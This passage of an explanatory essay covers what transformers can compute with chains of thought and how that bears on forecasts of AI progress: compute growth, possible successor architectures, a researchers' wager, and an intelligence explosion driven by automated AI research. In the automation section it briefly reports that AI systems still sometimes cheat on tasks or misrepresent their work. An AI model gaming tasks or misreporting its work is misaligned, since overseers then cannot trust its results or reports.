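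Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. In experiments on tasks such as combining shuffles and repeated squaring, models that used intermediate steps succeeded with a few layers, while models that didn't needed a great many or failed entirely.

How much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on the number of steps. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) with Kolaitis and Sengupta's tighter limit for short chains.

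| Steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| about n | everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| up to any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up all the moves so far, finds the last step when the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

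The difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. If the machine is at place 3 after 10 steps, attention can supply 3/10 and 1/10. If it is there again after 20 steps, attention supplies 3/20 and 1/20. These pairs differ, but as points in a plane they lie in the same direction from the origin. Layer normalization can rescale them to the same length, so that the query for one matches the key for the other. The proof uses an idealized form of attention and slightly modified normalization, so it doesn't apply exactly to the models people use.

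The claim that a model can't track the cups in one pass rests on an unproved conjecture. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for another task without relying on a conjecture. The input describes L functions, and the model has to apply them in order, each to the result of the one before. A decoder with L layers can't do this for long inputs unless it is very wide, but a narrow decoder with a single layer can if it writes out L steps.

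But the theorem applies only to extremely long texts. It requires the product of the number of heads, their width and the bits per number to be at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the text in tokens and L is the number of layers. With 64 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, the theorem rules nothing out, even for a one-layer model, until the text reaches about 10⁸² tokens.

The theory may predict little about ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts are a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought on them. After correcting errors in how answers were extracted, it found that writing steps lowered the score in one case, by 28.7 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the coding test HumanEval. The paper doesn't class HumanEval among the TC0 tasks, where the theory predicts the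 least need for intermediate steps. Training and answer format evidently matter, as well as what a network could compute in principle.

The 2017 decoder already read back each token it wrote, so chains of thought use the network in a new way without adding a new operation to it. But the memory a long chain needs depends on the architecture. A 30,000-token chain would need a 79-gigabyte cache in the earlier example model, which has 80 layers and ordinary attention, and a 27-megabyte cache in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

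## What follows for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend two trends, the growth of training computation and software progress, which is the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result. How far it makes sense to extend the second trend depends on where past software progress came from. Researchers have drawn four different forecasts from much the same record. Some expect software progress to slow as growth in computation slows, and some expect refinements of the transformer to be enough. Others think a successor could arrive abruptly, and still others think AI systems will soon do the research themselves and speed it up.

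### Slower growth in computation

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing power, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress too. Their argument has four premises: most of the past gain in training efficiency came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, those gains grow with the training budget, future gains will mostly be of the same kind, and budgets will grow more slowly than they have so far.

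Their account of past gains depends on long extrapolations and leaves out data. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. This fits their account poorly, and he thinks better data explains it more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

It is harder to say whether future gains will also depend on scale. Forethought describes algorithmic ideas as coming in pools that open up as compute budgets grow. The pool that opens at 10²⁷ FLOP could hold far more useful ideas than earlier pools, or far fewer. If this is right, past progress is a weaker guide to future progress, which could speed up or slow down.

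The budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and that rate looks hard to sustain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI companies already invest more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. A share that large can't quadruple many more times. But nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and cheaper chips could delay it.

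### One forecast under two assumptions

A short calculation shows how much depends on this argument. By Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, training efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, while computation rose 4.1-fold. If efficiency depends on time, because researchers find ideas at a steady rate, it keeps rising 2.1-fold a year whatever happens to budgets. If it depends on computation C, it grows as

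efficiency ∝ C^γ, with γ = ln 2.1 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.53

Effective computation is efficiency multiplied by computation, which gives the amount of computation the old method would need to match the result. The table shows how many times larger each quantity becomes in five years.

| Yearly growth in computation | Computation | Efficiency, if it depends on time | Efficiency, if it depends on computation | Effective computation, time | Effective computation, computation |
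|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 1,160 | 41 | 41 | 47,000 | 47,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 | 41 | 2.9 | 310 | 22 |
| none | 1 | 41 | 1 | 41 | 1 |

The assumptions give identical results as long as the old trend continues, so historical data can't easily separate them. If growth in computation slows to 1.5-fold a year, their results differ by a factor of 14. Suppose a capability needs a thousand times today's effective computation. On the old trend, it is 3.2 years away. With the slower growth in computation, it is 6 years away if efficiency depends on time and 11 years away if efficiency depends on computation.

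The truth is probably somewhere in between. In a similar comparison using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought found that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the budgets developers actually had, and would have doubled about every 13 months if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even in the slower case, nearly all the progress came from the switch to the transformer, so that rate is a poor estimate of what a steady flow of smaller ideas would produce.

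These efficiency figures also use the LSTM as their baseline. The steeper loss curve of a current transformer already includes its growing advantage over the LSTM, so a forecaster who starts from that curve and then adds another 2.1-fold gain a year for better algorithms counts that advantage twice.

The same question affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, on the grounds that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would after five years match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If much of the past fall came from growing budgets, a cap would stay effective for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Restricting algorithmic research while letting training runs grow would be less effective, because larger experiments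 make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice.

### Whether refining one design is enough

The case for staying with the transformer begins with the fact that models improved while its basic structure changed little. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, reviewed the design's first five years for a talk and concluded that nothing important in its core had changed. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he credited the improvement to new datasets, pretraining methods and extensions, and said that code from 2017 was still close to what people used. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems have since progressed from completing AI research tasks that take experts seconds, in 2023, to completing tasks that take them hours to days.

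If data, scale and training methods produced this improvement and can continue to do so, developers don't need a new architecture. One trader in Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?* stopped betting against the transformer for roughly this reason. The trader expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts a limited version of this argument, predicting that today's approach to scaling will continue until AI systems match human AI researchers and can help them find a better one.

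Rush's description fits the models of 2026 less well than those of 2022. Kimi K3 uses recurrent layers in place of most attention layers. One can still call this refinement, but that makes the term so broad that "refinement is enough" predicts little about what future models will look like.

The other sources of improvement may also run low. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have compensated with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which work well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They think further progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, because the refinements they measured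 gained so little.

Today's methods may also be unable to supply some abilities at a reasonable cost. Forethought points out that language models need far more examples than people do to learn a new skill, and that automating the whole economy this way would take a huge amount of data. It expects AI systems to find a more efficient learning algorithm, but this might involve better synthetic data or better in-context learning rather than a new architecture.

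The transformer's long survival is weaker evidence of its quality than it might seem. Rush noted that developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, which makes them cautious about major changes. Chipmakers then build hardware around the design that already works, which makes every alternative more expensive to try. These pressures would keep a merely good design in use almost as reliably as the best one. Developers could therefore continue with the transformer for several more years even if something better exists, so its survival is better evidence that they will keep using it than that they need it.

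### The wager between Rush and Frankle

Rush has a bet on this question with Jonathan Frankle, another machine-learning researcher. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Rush took the other side because he was interested in S4, a state-space model built very differently from a transformer, and because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. By October 2022 he was saying, "I think I'm going to lose this bet."

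Forecasters have mostly agreed with him about that. Frankle's side stood at 64% on Manifold in April 2026. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, a similar question posted in May 2024 stood at 72% that October. It rose to 90% by February 2025 and 98% by November 2025, though only 19 people had taken part. All these figures predate the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The gap between 64% and 98% may have less to do with technology than with how each group expected the word "transformer" to be interpreted.

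The wager's text doesn't define "Transformer-like", and people began asking early on what it covers. When a Manifold trader asked whether mixture-of-experts models count, another reported that Rush had said they do, as long as the experts are transformers. The answer about hybrids such as Jamba, an early model that combines attention with Mamba layers, was only a trader's opinion that they would count if the added components weren't breakthroughs in their own right. Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built mostly from transformer blocks would count and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

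A stricter definition doesn't remove the difficulty. In the Manifold market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a network is a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts. By that rule Kimi K3 could qualify, although 69 of its 93 layers are recurrent. But Mamba-2, which is close to linear attention, belongs to the family of models that Rush was betting on, so the result would depend on which research tradition a layer's name comes from.

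A more practical problem is that developers haven't published the designs of the models at the top of most benchmarks. If "Transformer-like" means a stack of blocks with at least some attention, Frankle very probably wins, since every leading open model uses attention and there is no sign that the closed ones don't. If it means softmax attention in most layers, outsiders can't check whether the closed models qualify. The outcome will therefore be better evidence about the general shape of leading models than about how much of the 2017 design they still use.

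### A successor that arrives abruptly

Some of the transformer's inventors expect something to replace it. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Llion Jones, who now runs research at the Japanese company Sakana AI, told a Munich conference in January 2026 that the transformer was a breakthrough in engineering rather than architecture. He thinks the real breakthroughs will need research without a plan, which the industry avoids.

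A few months later, Jones was due to debate the point with Łukasz Kaiser, a fellow inventor of the transformer who went on to help create OpenAI's reasoning models. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced the debate for May 5 in San Francisco, with Kaiser defending the transformer and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway joining Jones's side. The audience's applause was to decide the winner. Pathway develops an alternative architecture, and its chief executive was one of the moderators, so the event is a sign that prominent researchers disagree but not much evidence about who is right. The announcement also cited a newspaper prediction that post-transformer models would dominate AI in 2026. By December, hybrids had become common among open models, but none of the leading open models had abandoned attention.

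*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* makes a more technical case that the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that better engineering can't remove. Its main example is the quadratic-time proof by Duman Keles and colleagues, which originally relied on SETH, a hypothesis that has since been refuted. The essay also notes that a model with 70 billion weights would need roughly 320 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs less than one gigabyte, so refinements have greatly reduced the memory required without replacing the transformer.

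None of this implies that a successor to the transformer would arrive suddenly. The argument for a sudden arrival comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who describe progress as long periods of refinement separated by rare architectural transitions. They add that the best new ideas may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers could overlook them until someone tries them at scale.

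For example, suppose that the compute-equivalent gain from a new design is

f(C) = 0.5 · (C / 10¹⁸)^0.3

The exponent is close to the one for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. In an experiment with 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new design looks half as efficient as the old one, and most researchers would drop it. The two are equally efficient at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the new design is 63 times as efficient. Someone who discovered it in 2017 would have gained nothing at first, while a company that discovers it now and already has a large compute budget would get the whole gain immediately.

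Little data supports the claim that such transitions are rare. The reconstruction contains one architecture change with a large scale-dependent gain, and we can't estimate how often such changes happen from one example. Mixture-of-experts layers may be a second, if the higher estimates of their gain are right, and developers adopted them gradually over several years.

Forethought also doubts that a large gain could stay hidden for long. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers would notice. So a design can stay hidden only while experiments are too small to show its advantage. Frontier companies run experiments far above 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they would probably find the design in the example fairly soon, unless they discarded it after the first small test.

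Byrnes expects a sudden change for a different reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he predicts that a new paradigm will eventually replace language models and lead very quickly to superintelligence. He believes that once researchers find a working approach, they soon get close to the best efficiency it allows with the available data and hardware. He cites the history of language models as support, because by his count the learning algorithm has improved fairly little since the transformer. He also expects that the new paradigm won't depend on training data and will need very little computation to get from random weights to general intelligence, so researchers could run many experiments quickly and no obstacle would delay them for long.

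Others disagree, arguing that any new approach leaves room for many improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Progress after a breakthrough would then be much slower. Byrnes admits that the comparison with language models isn't very strong evidence. His assumptions about data and computation are the weakest part of his case, because they concern a method that nobody has built.

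His view is also hard to combine with that of Gundlach and colleagues. If a successor shows its advantage only in very large training runs, the companies with the most computing power will probably find it. If it needs very little computation, small experiments should reveal it, so almost anyone could find it. Either would surprise forecasters who extend smooth trends, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

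### AI systems as AI researchers

Automated AI research could make all these forecasts out of date by causing an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, are mainly concerned with a version driven by software alone. In this version, AI systems take over the research and produce better AI systems, which then form a larger and more capable workforce on the same chips.

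The argument has to show that AI can do the research, that more research effort produces enough progress to keep the loop accelerating, and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

The evidence on automation is strong for programming and weaker for research as a whole. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In some situations AI systems are also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But they still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains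 so far are below the threshold for an intelligence explosion but probably approaching it.

With full automation, the computing power of a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs now. Whether this would lead to an explosion depends on r, the returns to research effort. If A is the efficiency of AI software and R is all the research effort so far, then

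A ∝ R^r

so doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. After full automation on a fixed number of chips, the effort per year is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is therefore proportional to

A^(1 − 1/r)

With r = 1, the growth rate stays constant. With r = 1.5, it doubles by the time software is eight times as efficient, so each round of progress takes less time than the one before. With r = 0.75, it halves over the same improvement, and the explosion ends.

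Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. These estimates come from limited historical data, and Ho notes that the published range includes values above and below 1.

A serious objection to these numbers is that scale was important to past progress, but training computation would hardly grow during a software-driven explosion. Forethought, which otherwise considers an explosion plausible, concedes that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. This would halve r, lowering the estimates above to between 0.6 and 0.95, entirely below the threshold. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

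Ho agrees that earlier models exaggerate the role of research effort, since they leave out what larger training runs contributed. But they also use a figure of about threefold a year for software progress, while his best guess is tenfold, which he thinks would raise r several-fold. The two corrections work in opposite directions, and he doesn't claim to know which is larger. He can imagine automated researchers finding many improvements that work at any scale, or building better environments for reinforcement learning. He is doubtful because people would probably have found such improvements already if they were easy. Overall he now considers an explosion less likely than he did, though he still gives about a 15% chance to software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year.

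Forethought also suggests that dependence on scale might make an explosion more likely later on. If more compute makes new kinds of algorithms useful, automated researchers who start after a long build-up to 10³² FLOP could find many that would have been useless at 10²⁷. Evidence that past gains depended on scale is therefore mainly evidence against an explosion that starts soon.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which is a separate constraint from the size of the final training run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace this computing power. In the paper's baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a larger workforce can make up for a shortage of chips. In an alternative model, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, labour and computing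 power are almost perfect complements. In that case, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve hardly more.

It isn't clear which model is closer to reality. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from small runs, and that more research might produce better methods. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues suspect that good ideas can also look bad at small scale, which would make large experiments even more necessary. A very capable AI researcher might be able to tell from theory or a few small tests which ideas will work at large scale, but there is little public evidence on this.

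Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much the others contribute to progress. Making AI labour cheaper therefore helps less and less unless AI also becomes capable of more of these tasks. The model deliberately leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether an intelligence explosion would overcome limits on that computing power. Training time also limits the pace of research, because large runs can take three months or more and a bigger workforce doesn't directly shorten them.

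A new architecture could slow automated researchers down for a while, an effect Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models can work with the transformer so well because their training data contains millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it. If AI systems invented a successor, no such material would exist, and a few papers describing it wouldn't be enough for models that need many examples to learn. The systems could write the missing material themselves, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. They would therefore be worse at improving the new design than the old one, at least until they could learn from fewer examples. Forethought expects this and other data problems to make an intelligence explosion take at most about twice as long, assuming it gets past the limits on computation.
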